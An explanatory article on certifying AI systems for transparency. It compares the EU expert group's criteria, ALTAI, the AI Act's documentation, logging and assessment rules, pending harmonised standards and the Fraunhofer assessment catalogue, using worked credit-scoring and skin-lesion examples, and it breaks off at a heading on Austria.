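# Explainability, traceability and communication as criteria for certifying AI systems

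## What certifying an AI system means, and the three transparency criteria

Certification is a formal statement by an assessor that a product, an organisation or a person meets stated requirements. The Energy Star label on American appliances, for example, depends on it. Governments and standards bodies are now extending certification to AI systems, meaning software that scores loan applications, ranks job candidates or answers customers' questions, usually with a model trained on past examples. Transparency is one of the requirements they set most often.

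European guidelines from 2019 divide transparency into three criteria. Traceability means keeping records from which someone can reconstruct a system's data, development steps, versions and individual outputs. Explainability means being able to give a person an understandable and correct account of why the system produced an output. Communication means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and what it can and cannot do. Traceability is easier to check than explainability, because comparing a log with what happened is ordinary audit work, while no settled method exists for showing that an explanation of a complex model is true.

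### From requirement to certificate

The basic terms come from *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020), a joint vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". In *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Carnahan and Phelps (2018) divide the procedure into a series of steps.

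Certification starts with a stated requirement. For example, a bank that scores loan applications with a computer model might have to keep the applicant's data, the model version and the score for every decision. An assessor then collects evidence by testing, inspection or audit, perhaps by picking forty past refusals and asking for the file on each. The bank receives a certificate only if a reviewer decides that the evidence shows it meets the requirement. The certificate gives an assurance, which ISO/IEC distinguish from a legal guarantee.

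After certification, the assessor repeats some or all of the checks, a process called surveillance, and the body that issued the certificate can suspend or withdraw it. For example, the US Federal Communications Commission requires the private bodies that certify radio transmitters to take samples from suppliers or the market, check them again and report every year (Carnahan and Phelps). A certified transmitter stays the same, but a bank may retrain its credit model every few months, and the certificate then covers a version the bank no longer uses.

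A certificate also provides assurance only about what its requirement covers. Carnahan and Phelps use the example of a coffee pot. If the standard covers the cord but not the heating element, a pass gives no confidence that the pot is electrically safe. Similarly, if a rule requires a bank to give reasons for its refusals but not the true reasons, compliance does not show that the stated reasons are the true ones.

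ISO/IEC also distinguishes verification from validation, which matters for transparency. Verification confirms that a claim is true, typically a claim about something that has already happened, while validation confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. An assessor can verify that the bank logged a decision in March, but can at best validate the claim that next year's applicants will understand their refusal letters.

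### What gets certified, and by whom

"Certified AI" on a website can mean that a product, an organisation's management system or a person has been certified. Product certification covers the system itself, which in the bank's case is the credit model and the software around it. Management system certification covers how an organisation runs its affairs. ISO 9001 is the familiar standard for quality, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is its counterpart for AI. Auditors compare the organisation's written policies with the standard and then check that staff follow them. A bank could legitimately hold such a certificate without any outsider having inspected its credit model. Personnel certification covers an individual's competence, often tested by an exam, and does not cover the products that person goes on to build.

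What a certificate means also depends on who performed the assessment. ISO/IEC call an assessment first-party if the provider performs it, second-party if a customer or someone else with a user's interest does, and third-party if the assessor is independent of the provider and has no such interest. They reserve the word "certification" for third-party statements and call a provider's statement about its own product a "declaration". An assessment by a hired consultant still counts as first-party if the consultant acts on the provider's behalf and under its control.

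Declarations have their place. According to Carnahan and Phelps they suit cases where a failure would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls keep suppliers honest. A third party may deserve more confidence because the rules require its decision to be free of commercial pressure, and a further layer, accreditation, exists to check that the certifiers are competent and impartial. (ISO itself certifies nobody. As ISO's *Conformity assessment* page explains, anyone who wants a certificate has to go to an outside body.)

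### The expert group's definitions and questions

The three transparency criteria come from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent panel that the European Commission set up in June 2018. The group presented its guidelines on 8 April 2019, after a consultation on a draft drew more than 500 comments. The Commission's page *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists transparency as one of seven requirements, along with others such as human oversight, robustness and privacy.

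*Explainable AI* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey that adopts the group's framework, restates the three definitions. For traceability, the provider documents the system's decisions and the data sets and processes behind them, including how it collected and labelled the data and which algorithms it used. For explainability, which the survey calls interpretability, people must be able to understand and follow the decisions, and anyone whose life a system significantly affects should be able to demand a proper explanation. The organisation should also be able to explain why it uses the system. Communication gives people a right to know that they are interacting with an AI system and, where necessary, to turn to a human instead. It also includes telling users how well the system performs and what its limits are.

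These are principles, and an assessor needs questions. The group supplied some in July 2020, after a trial in the second half of 2019, with the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). Under traceability the provider or deployer answers whether it has:

- measures for traceability over the system's whole life;
- continuous checks on the quality of the input data, and of the outputs;
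- the ability to trace which data, and which model or rules, led to a given decision;
- adequate logs of the decisions.

The group asks just two questions about explainability: whether the organisation explained the system's decisions to users, and whether it continuously surveys them on whether they understand. Its questions about communication include whether users of chatbots and similar systems know that they are not talking to a human. It also asks whether users are told the purpose, criteria and limitations of the system's decisions, including the system's benefits, risks and error rates, and whether they get training material and disclaimers.

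The group makes a large concession by accepting that an explanation of why a model produced an output "is not always possible". In such cases, it says other measures may be required, such as traceability, auditability and open communication about what the system can do, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. Without an exception of this kind, a large share of modern systems might fail certification. But the group wants explanations so that people can contest decisions, and a complete log does little to help a rejected applicant contest a refusal that nobody can explain.

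ALTAI is a self-assessment, and the group declines to guarantee that a system assessed with it meets the requirements. According to the Insight Centre's *How to complete ALTAI*, the guide to the web version, only the organisation that fills in the list sees the results. These results can depend on who fills in the list. *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI*, by Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud (2026), compared four separate assessments of a product recommender that a Norwegian marketplace for used goods had bought off the shelf. The transparency score was zero in one researcher's assessment, about 3 in those of the other two researchers, and about 4 in the assessment by the company's own staff, although the staff could not answer several questions about the recommender's internals.

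Four assessments of a single product are limited evidence. Part of the spread in scores reflects missing information, because the researchers deliberately worked without the vendor's technical documents. An outside certifier with the right to demand those documents would eliminate that part. The rest came from assessors interpreting broad questions differently, which would also be a problem for a third party. Tokas and colleagues conclude that the scores are useful for starting a discussion but should not be treated as measurements.

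### One credit model in three versions

The criteria differ in what they concern, whom they serve and what an assessor can look at.

| Criterion | Object | Main audience | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Data, development steps, versions, single decisions | Assessors, engineers, investigators | Logs, version histories, a re-run of a past decision |
| Explainability | The reasons for an output | Affected persons, the deployer's staff | Explanations set against the model's behaviour; tests of understanding |
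| Communication | The system's existence, purpose and limits | Users, affected persons | Notices, letters and instructions; surveys of what people noticed |

It is tempting to think that a well-run system will satisfy all of them together. The bank's credit model shows otherwise.

Suppose first that the model is a neural network and that the bank keeps perfect records. Every applicant receives a letter stating that an automated system scores applications and how often it errs. When a refused applicant complains, the bank retrieves her data and the exact version of the model, runs the case again and gets exactly the same score. But when she asks what counted against her, neither the bank's staff nor the engineers who built the network can tell her. The bank meets the traceability and communication criteria but fails on explainability.

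Suppose the bank replaces the network with a scorecard. It adds points for years in the same job, subtracts points for each missed payment, and lends to anyone who scores above 60. Applicants know about the scorecard, and a loan officer can go through it with them line by line on the day of the decision. But the bank has changed the points several times and overwritten the old version each time. When an applicant who was refused in March complains in September, the bank can't show which version it used. The officer's explanation may have been correct, but the bank can no longer prove it because the system lacks traceability.

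In the third version, the bank keeps every record, and its credit officers see a sound explanation beside each score. A branch manager signs the refusal letter, which does not mention a model. Applicants assume that a person weighed their case, so none of them asks for the explanation that the bank could give. This is a failure of communication, but ALTAI's questions on communication might not reveal it. They concern "users", while the High-Level Expert Group on AI calls people affected by a system "subjects", such as someone whose benefits depend on its decision. A bank that thinks of its credit officers as the users could answer yes to every question. The group does ask whether subjects know that a decision is algorithmic, but it put that question under a different requirement, human agency and oversight, so an assessor who examined only transparency could miss it.

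### Black boxes and how people explain them

The second and third versions can be fixed with discipline, by keeping the old scorecards and rewriting the letter. The first is harder to fix because of how such models are made.

Programmers write the rules in conventional software, but a learned model's rules come from data. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit past cases, which for the bank are old loans with known outcomes. A neural network passes its inputs through many layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear steps. It can have millions of weights or far more, and hardly any of them represent something a loan officer would recognise. Engineers call such a model a black box even when nothing about it is secret, because the bank can print out every weight and still not know why it refused someone a loan.

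One option is to build an interpretable model, which is simple enough for people to read directly, like the scorecard. Long and colleagues report the common view that simpler models are less accurate. The other option is to keep the network and use a separate method to explain its output afterwards, which is called a post-hoc explanation. There are several types of post-hoc method.

A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. Suppose the network estimates an applicant's risk of default at 31 per cent, and the average for applicants is 12 per cent. An attribution might split the difference of 19 percentage points into +14 for two missed payments, +8 for a low income and −3 for a long time at the same address. In Shapley explanations, which Long and colleagues list among the methods for single decisions, the contributions add up to the difference from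 the average in this way.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the input that would have changed the output. For example, it might tell a loan applicant that she would have got the loan with one missed payment instead of two. This gives her something to act on, but it leaves out most of the factors the model used.

A surrogate model is a simpler model that imitates a complex one and that people interpret in its place. It can be global, such as a small decision tree fitted to a whole network, or local, covering only cases similar to the one being explained, as in the widely used method LIME. A surrogate's explanations can be wrong. If a tree matches a network's decisions on 95 of a bank's 100 applicants, then for each of the other five it explains a decision the bank did not make. Even for the 95, it may reach the same decision for different reasons.

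That weakness concerns faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with persuasiveness. Suppose the network refused an applicant because of her postcode, but the explanation on the officer's screen names her low income. The officer and the applicant both find this sensible, and a survey would record that both understood the explanation, even though it is false. A printout of every weighted sum in the network, by contrast, would be perfectly faithful but would persuade nobody.

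An assessor with access to the model has some chance of catching the false explanation. They can raise the income in the applicant's file, leave everything else unchanged and run the model again. If the score hardly moves, income was probably not the reason, although testing one input at a time can miss the effects of inputs in combination. A survey of users would not catch the false explanation, yet it is the only check on explanations that ALTAI's two explainability questions provide for. The group's glossary also defines explainability by whether non-experts can understand the system, and leaves open whether what they understand is correct. A certificate based on those two questions alone would therefore not establish that the system's explanations are correct.

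### Other definitions of transparency

Other bodies define the scope of transparency differently. In *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues compared seven documents: the expert group's guidelines, the EU's AI Act, an international standard on AI terminology (ISO/IEC 22989), a classification framework from the OECD, an engineering-ethics standard (IEEE 7000), and two German documents, one from the electrical engineering association VDE and one from the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS. They rated each document on 24 criteria as yes, no or unclear. At least two of the seven researchers read each document, and they referred disagreements to a group of at least five.

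Only five of the 24 criteria received a yes for all seven documents. Every document contains transparency requirements for development and for operation, covers training data, treats users as an audience, and calls for information that suits its audience. Six of the seven connect transparency with explanations of particular outputs; IEEE 7000 does not, because it is about system design in general. Five clearly require that users be told they are dealing with AI. Genovesi and colleagues name the expert group's guidelines, the AI Act and the Fraunhofer catalogue as documents that make traceability and communication integral parts of transparency.

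The most awkward result for certification is that, in the ratings by Genovesi and colleagues, only four of the documents clearly name testing and auditing organisations among those who need transparency, and only two, the AI Act and the VDE document, name regulators. A provider could follow one of the other documents closely and still have prepared little that an assessor can use.

The researchers acknowledge that their ratings involve judgement. They also make slips, such as describing the OECD framework as an exception on development and operation in the text but giving it a yes for both in the table. Their broader finding, that no two of the documents share a fully compatible idea of transparency, does not depend on any single rating. This is partly because most of the documents list measures without defining what the measures are for. Researchers have nonetheless taken up the expert group's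 three terms. Karanxha and Ofem (2025), in *Evaluating Transparency in the Development of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, reviewed 28 studies that propose or apply ways of evaluating transparency and found traceability, explainability and communication among the recurring themes. The methods for evaluating them were often qualitative checklists or case studies from one field, which makes results hard to compare.

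So two certificates of "transparency" may mean different things, and a reader has to check the requirements behind each. For systems on the European market, many of those requirements now come from the AI Act, which sets general demands and leaves the concrete technical measures to standards.

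## The EU AI Act: what the law requires and who checks it

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI systems according to their risk. It bans a few uses, sets detailed requirements for systems it calls high-risk, and leaves most systems with few duties or none. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan among the high-risk uses. The Commission also says the law is needed partly because opaque AI systems make unfair decisions hard to detect.

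Most of the duties fall on the provider. If a software firm sells a credit model to a bank, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds a model for its own use is both. A bank can also become the provider of a model it bought, for example by putting its own name on it. In that case, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a European Union amendment of July 2026, requires the original provider to hand over enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

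The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

### Documentation, logs and instructions for use

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents. For a credit model they include:

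- the intended purpose, the version and its relation to earlier versions;
- the general logic of the model, the main design choices and what the model optimises;
- the origin of the training data, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it;
- the test procedures, with dated and signed reports;
- the accuracy to expect, including for particular groups of people.

This duty mainly serves traceability, because an assessor can use the file to reconstruct how the provider built the model. It contributes less to explainability, because a loan officer cannot learn from a description of a network's general logic why the network refused a particular applicant. Small and medium-sized firms, and since the amendment somewhat larger ones, may use a simplified form, which outside assessors must accept.

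*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the amendment left Articles 12 and 13 unchanged. Article 12 is the most direct traceability rule in the Act. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, follow its performance after sale, and monitor its daily operation. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Banks keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

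Article 13 covers what the provider tells the deployer, mainly through instructions for use. These must describe the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and limits and, where relevant, explain how to collect and read the logs. The article therefore serves communication, but only between provider and deployer. Other provisions set duties towards the public, chiefly Article 50 on disclosing AI and Article 86 on explanations for affected persons. Article 13 also requires that deployers be able to interpret the system's output, which is the Act's main link to explainability for the people who operate a system.

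### A log entry for one refused loan

For remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for a wanted face, Article 12 specifies a minimum log: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. It gives no such list for credit scoring, so the provider has to decide what to record based on the article's general purposes for logging. The invented example below shows what a useful entry for one decision might look like.

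| Field | Entry | Use to an assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Case and time | Application 48213, 3 March 2028, 10:42 | Find the matching file at the bank |
| Versions | Model 4.2, data preparation 1.9, a checksum for each | Retrieve the exact software |
| Inputs as the model received them | Income €1,900 a month, two missed payments, six years at the address | Compare them with the application form |
| Source of the inputs | Credit bureau report of 2 March | Trace a wrong figure to its origin |
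| Output | Default risk 31 per cent, limit for lending 20 per cent | Re-run the case and compare |
| Explanation on the officer's screen | Missed payments +14, income +8, address −3 | See what the officer saw, and test it |
| Warnings | None | Spot cases unlike the training data |
| Human action | Officer 117 confirmed the refusal at 10:55 | Check whether a person reviewed the case |

The third row matters because a log that only points to the application form would not show errors in the data the model received. For example, if the applicant wrote €1,900 on the form but the model received €190, the model may have worked correctly and still produced a wrong refusal.

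The log entry is of limited use without the software, because an assessor can re-run the case only with model 4.2 and the program that prepared its data. Article 12 requires events to be recorded, but it does not require every old model to be kept. The minimum retention period is also short, at six months. If an applicant who was refused on 3 March complains on 20 September, the bank may already have deleted the entry unless another record-keeping duty required it to keep the entry longer. However, data protection law limits how long the bank may keep the log, because it contains her income and payment history.

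### Whether Article 13 requires reasons for individual outputs

Under Article 13, a high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Commentators disagree about whether the provider must explain each output or only supply good instructions.

*Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2025), a paper for the think tank CERRE, argues that good instructions are generally enough to meet the Act's interpretability requirements. It distinguishes a broad sense of interpretability, understanding how a system works in general, from a narrow sense, understanding why it produced a certain output. Information about the system's characteristics, capabilities and limits provides the broad understanding, and for most systems Schnurr would accept it as satisfying the requirement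 on outputs too. A model card, a standard summary of a model's uses, training data and test results, could contain much of this information. Explanations of single outputs, or models that people can read directly, would be necessary only where nothing else can reduce the risk. Schnurr would use guidelines for each field to identify those cases.

Schnurr bases the argument partly on the state of the technology, finding no method that works everywhere. Interpretable models regularly lose some accuracy, though other researchers dispute this, and post-hoc explanations do not always match what the model did. The LIME method can give contradictory explanations for the same input. There is also no agreed way to measure interpretability, which makes it hard to say how much would be enough. Schnurr cites Panigutti and colleagues, who likewise concluded in 2023 that the Act does not mandate explainable-AI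 methods, but they analysed the Commission's original proposal, not the final law. Amazon and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the project, along with two national regulators. CERRE says that they bear no responsibility for the contents, though Schnurr's reading is the less demanding one for providers.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) takes a stricter reading of the Act and translates its requirements into checks that an assessor could carry out. The first check under Article 13 is whether the system gives understandable explanations of its outputs, using a recognised technique such as feature attribution or a surrogate model. A provider that supplied only a manual, however good, would fail this check. The paper does not present its checks as a definitive interpretation of the law, nor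 does it argue against Schnurr.

However, the wording of the Act gives the stricter reading some support, because parts of Articles 13 and 14 would add little if a general description always sufficed. Article 13 lists information for interpreting outputs separately from information about the system's capabilities, and also mentions technical measures that make interpretation easier. Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing the system be able to interpret its outputs correctly, taking into account the tools available for doing so.

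The law does not specify which of two senses of "interpret" it means. Suppose the loan officer sees a default risk of 31 per cent. In the first sense, she can interpret this figure if she knows from the manual that it is the estimated chance of default within a year and how often such estimates are wrong. In the second, she can interpret it only if she knows that two missed payments were the main reason for it. Because Article 13 does not apply yet, no provider has had to defend either reading before an authority.

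For credit scoring, the stricter reading seems better. The officer is supposed to be able to overrule the model, and an overall error rate does not help her recognise which refusals are wrong. But the qualifiers "sufficiently" and "where applicable" make it difficult to claim that every high-risk system needs explanations of individual outputs. Schnurr's exception for serious risks could well cover credit, so the two sides may disagree less in practice than their general rules suggest.

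Both readings leave open whether the explanations have to be true. The Act requires the instructions for use to be correct, but does not state this requirement for explanations of individual outputs. A provider could therefore satisfy both readings with correct instructions and an understandable explanation that gives the wrong reason for an output.

### Which checks look at documents and which at the model

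Buscemi and colleagues, researchers at institutes in Luxembourg and Sweden, add quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping to the seven requirements of the expert group's 2019 guidelines. They divide the resulting eleven requirements into 48 smaller ones with 66 checks. They call a check a test if it measures how the system behaves, and a control if it concerns documents, procedures or safeguards. Their checks for transparency are as follows.

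| Check | What the assessor verifies | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Local interpretability | The system explains its outputs understandably, with a recognised technique | Test |
| Saliency maps | A visual display highlights the relevant regions of the input | Test |
| Model cards | Standard documentation of the model exists and is up to date | Control |
| Datasheets | Documents describe the origin and composition of the data | Control |
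| AI identity notices | Users learn that they are dealing with an AI system | Control |
| Disclaimers | The system's limits and assumptions are open to users | Control |
| Risk communication | Users learn of known risks and uncertainties | Control |
| Understandable language | Plain language explains the technical terms | Control |

Only the first two checks concern the model's outputs. One of these, saliency maps, is mostly used for images, so in effect only the other applies to a credit model that works from a dozen figures per applicant. The assessor examines documents for model cards and datasheets, and examines the notices and wording that users see for the other four checks.

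Even the one remaining test is weaker than its label suggests. A system passes if it produces understandable explanations with a recognised technique, and the assessor does not have to compare them with the model's behaviour. The saliency check refers to "relevant" regions, but Buscemi and colleagues give no method for finding which regions were relevant to the model.

They tried the mapping on a system at Scania, the Swedish vehicle manufacturer, that detects cyberattacks on the networks inside vehicles. For the explainability check, they report that the project uses SHAP, a feature attribution method based on Shapley values, to validate which features contributed, and that the system's logical rules provide a second kind of reasoning. SHAP is also part of the validation evidence, but an attribution method's output does not show that its attributions are faithful. Although the logical rules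 might offer an independent comparison, the case study does not report one. The project is still under way, and several entries describe what the team should do rather than what it found.

Across the whole mapping, 13 of the 66 checks are tests, and five of these concern robustness and accuracy. One of the five checks on technical documentation is a test. It concerns evidence of performance. All four checks on record-keeping are controls: the assessor confirms that a logging system, version control, a record of where models and data came from, and rules for deleting old records are in place. (Buscemi and colleagues put the duty to keep logs in Article 18. That article covers documents, and logs come under Article 19.)

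An assessor could test the bank's logging directly by sending a hundred known applications through the system, checking the log for a hundred correct entries, and then re-running ten of them from the archive. This would take an afternoon or two and would show much more than a written logging policy. The version-control check is already meant to reproduce earlier states of the system, so adding this test would require only a small extension of the mapping.

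### Who carries out the assessment

Under Article 43, the provider performs the conformity assessment alone for most uses in Annex III. In this procedure, called internal control, the provider confirms that its quality management system meets the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that its development process matches the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking, the sign on products that meet EU law. Credit scoring is one of these uses, so a bank's credit model can carry a CE marking although nobody outside the provider has examined it. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, the result is a first-party declaration, not a certificate.

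Biometric systems are the exception in Annex III, according to the recitals of the amendment. Their provider may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or, where the Commission has adopted them, common specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has designated.

A notified body can examine much more than the provider's documents. It has access to the training and test data, and it can demand further tests or run its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It can access the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after other reasonable means have failed. This restriction may matter little when an assessor tests explanations by altering inputs, which requires no access to the parameters.

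AI systems in regulated products are assessed under the product's own law, and that assessment includes the AI Act's requirements. For example, a notified body that examines a medical device would also examine the AI inside it. But the amendment makes clear that a manufacturer does not need an outside assessor just because a product contains high-risk AI. Where the product law lets manufacturers who apply harmonised standards assess their own products, they may still do so, provided they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where equivalent product rules may replace some of the AI Act's duties, possibly including those on documentation, logging and transparency.

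A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial, so a provider that described quarterly retraining in advance could keep the original declaration. Systems that were lawfully on the market before the rules apply do not need an assessment until their design changes significantly, and this exemption also covers later units of the same type and model.

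Public authorities can check self-assessed systems once they are on the market. For banks, this is normally the job of the financial supervisor, which can demand the technical documentation. If the documentation is good, the supervisor can trace how the provider built the model. But finding the true reasons for a credit refusal depends on tests that the law does not specify.

### Standards that do not exist yet

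The Act's requirements are general, and harmonised standards are supposed to make them concrete. According to the European Commission's request for AI standards, a high-risk system that conforms to a standard referenced in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, to the extent that the standard covers them. A standard that covered only logging would therefore give no presumption of conformity with Article 13.

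A provider of credit models assesses itself with or without standards, but standards would change the criteria it uses. A logging standard could list the fields for a decision record, and a transparency standard could specify when a system has to explain individual outputs, which might largely settle the dispute over Article 13 in practice. For biometric systems and some products, standards would also make self-assessment possible, which may reduce outside checking.

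According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service updated on 21 October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver standards for the AI Act by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The EU's legislators cited the delay and the late appointment of national authorities as reasons for postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

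The first standard to appear was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader suite for organisations that provide AI systems. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October, when the Commission's decision citing it appeared in the Official Journal. EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, so a provider that follows it still has to decide for itself what a credit log should contain.

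Two draft standards address transparency more directly. prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and ISO/IEC 24970, an international text, covers logging in AI systems. According to the European Parliament, EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard for the Act to have appeared by October 2026, and the others were still in development, so neither draft yet gives a provider a presumption of conformity.

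Outsiders cannot easily follow how the standards are drafted. A civil society organisation complained about this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. According to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, the complainant objected that the standards bodies do not have to disclose who works on the standards and do not publish the minutes of their meetings. It also argued that the Commission had failed to ensure a balanced representation of interests. The standards bodies are private, but manufacturers that rely on a cited standard are automatically deemed compliant with the law, as the Commission says in a reply in the European Ombudsman's file. If a committee decides that a good manual satisfies Article 13, that decision will affect rejected loan applicants,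 who may never learn who argued for it.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. In her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account, reviews the substance of their standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. But she also suggested ways to make the procedures more open, and made this request public two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

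## Certification schemes in Germany, Austria and Switzerland: how assessors grade transparency

The EU has no harmonised standards on transparency yet, so anyone who wants to certify an AI system must first write the detailed requirements. Research institutes and testing companies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland have been doing this since about 2021. Their schemes have similar requirements for records but very different ones for explanations. The German catalogue includes a test of whether an explanation depends on the model at all. The first version of the Austrian scheme required no explanations from any system it could certify. The Swiss scheme uses standard tools to generate explanations, but in its published example the researchers judged those explanations by eye.

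### How the Fraunhofer catalogue sets requirements

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023) presents the AI Assessment Catalog of Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute. The German original appeared in July 2021. Developers can use the catalogue to prepare their documentation, and assessors can use it to review that documentation or to plan their own tests, which give a higher level of assurance.

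The catalogue sets no pass marks because, Poretschkin and colleagues argue, a threshold that suits one application would be too lax or too strict for another. Instead, the provider analyses the risks of its own system, derives criteria from them and justifies each one. The assessor then judges whether the criteria are demanding enough and whether the system meets them. As a result, two competing products can pass against different criteria.

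Transparency is one of the catalogue's six dimensions, along with fairness, autonomy and control, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. It covers only technical matters (explanations, records and the ability to reproduce results), so it is narrower than in the expert group's guidelines. Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system falls under autonomy and control, where the provider describes its notices, user manual and complaint channels, including human contacts. A good result for transparency therefore gives no assurance about communication. The provider may leave out the AI notice if it can justify the omission as proportionate.

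For each measure, the catalogue specifies whether the provider must supply documentation, a test report, a process description, or some combination of these. A test report must describe the set-up, the test data and the results.

### A skin-lesion classifier, step by step

Suppose a company sells a neural network that classifies photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign, and dermatologists use it when deciding which lesions to remove. Next to each result, the software displays a heat map, a form of feature attribution that colours the pixels that most influenced the result.

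The provider first rates the system's "protection requirement" for transparency as low, medium or high. The rating is high if a lack of transparency would make the system useless for its purpose, make it workable only at unreasonable cost, or break the law. The catalogue's example of a high rating is a medical diagnosis that nobody can trace, so the skin-lesion software qualifies. An example of a medium rating is a system that handles customer queries, such as those about credit, where a lack of transparency makes it harder to answer someone who asks for reasons.

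If the transparency dimension is rated low, the assessor skips it. In the example of a door that opens by face recognition, a supervisor can look at the face of anyone wrongly refused, and a list of the facial features behind the error would add nothing. But the rating applies to the whole dimension, so the assessor also skips its requirements on logs and archives. The company might well want those records if the door repeatedly refuses the same employee.

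With a medium or high rating, the provider works through four risk areas. For the skin-lesion software, the evidence might look like this.

| Step | What the provider has to show | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Protection requirement | A rating of "high", with reasons | Documentation |
| Users and affected persons | Why it did not use a model that people can read directly; how it explains results; that dermatologists understand the heat maps; how it answers questions | Documentation, test reports, a process |
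| Experts | Why it chose this heat map method; that the maps depend on the model and stay stable for similar photographs | Documentation, test reports |
| Auditability | Archived training images, model weights, software versions, logged inputs and outputs | Documentation, processes |
| Control of dynamics | When it repeats the tests, for example after retraining; how it notices new laws or user needs | Documentation, processes, test reports |
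| Overall judgement | Which requirements it missed and how serious the remaining risks are | Documentation |

The provider can run a user study to show that dermatologists understand the heat maps. The catalogue suggests as a criterion that "a significant proportion" of participants confirm that the explanations are clear, and that the participants' qualifications match those of the intended users. The provider decides what proportion is significant. Poretschkin and colleagues note that a heat map may help a doctor but would not make things clearer for a patient. The provider may argue that explanations for patients would be excessive, as long as it documents its reasons.

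In another test, the provider checks whether the heat maps highlight the parts of the photograph that people consider relevant. The result can mislead if, for example, the network has learned that photographs with a ruler in them usually show malignant lesions, because doctors measure the lesions that worry them. A heat map that highlighted the ruler would fail the test despite being correct, while one that always highlighted the lesion would pass without showing what the network was doing. Still, a failed test would at least prompt someone to ask about the ruler.

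The catalogue's best test of faithfulness is a "sanity check". The provider randomly shuffles the labels on the training photographs, so that "malignant" and "benign" no longer mean anything, and trains the network again. Because the retrained network works very differently from the original, its heat maps should look different too. If they look much the same, the heat-map method is probably just tracing edges in the photograph. The check can expose a bad method, but passing it does not show that any particular heat map is right. It also requires a full training run, and an outside assessor can repeat it only with the training data and code.

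The catalogue also lists fidelity as a possible criterion, but defines it as the smallest possible difference between the prediction the explanation suggests and the model's actual prediction. This measures only whether the results agree, so an explanation, like the surrogate models described earlier, could match the network's prediction for every photograph and still give the wrong reasons.

For auditability, the catalogue requires records of the training data, exact versions of software packages, model weights, and inputs and outputs during operation. If the model's results involve chance, the provider may also have to store intermediate calculations. Keeping patients' photographs can conflict with data protection, which is a separate dimension. None of the six measures for auditability describes a test. The provider has to explain how its records make results reproducible, but does not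 have to reproduce one. Across the transparency dimension, nine of the 24 measures call for a test report, one of them only if there is reason to suspect a problem. Auditability is the only criterion without a test, which is odd because it is the easiest to test. An assessor is still free to pick twenty old photographs and run them through the model again.

At the end, the provider lists the requirements it did not meet and classifies the remaining risks as negligible, acceptable or unacceptable. Assessors then weigh these risks against the other dimensions, because transparency can conflict with them. For example, a model that people can read directly might miss more melanomas, and publishing details of a system can help attackers. Assessors can accept an unmet requirement if the gap is within reasonable limits and the provider plausibly shows that such a trade-off makes it unavoidable.

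The grade therefore rests on an argument that another assessor might not accept. A provider does not have to take every measure in the catalogue, as long as the measures it takes are sufficient together. For example, it could leave out the sanity check and still pass if the assessor accepted its other evidence.

### Austria: checking how the model was made

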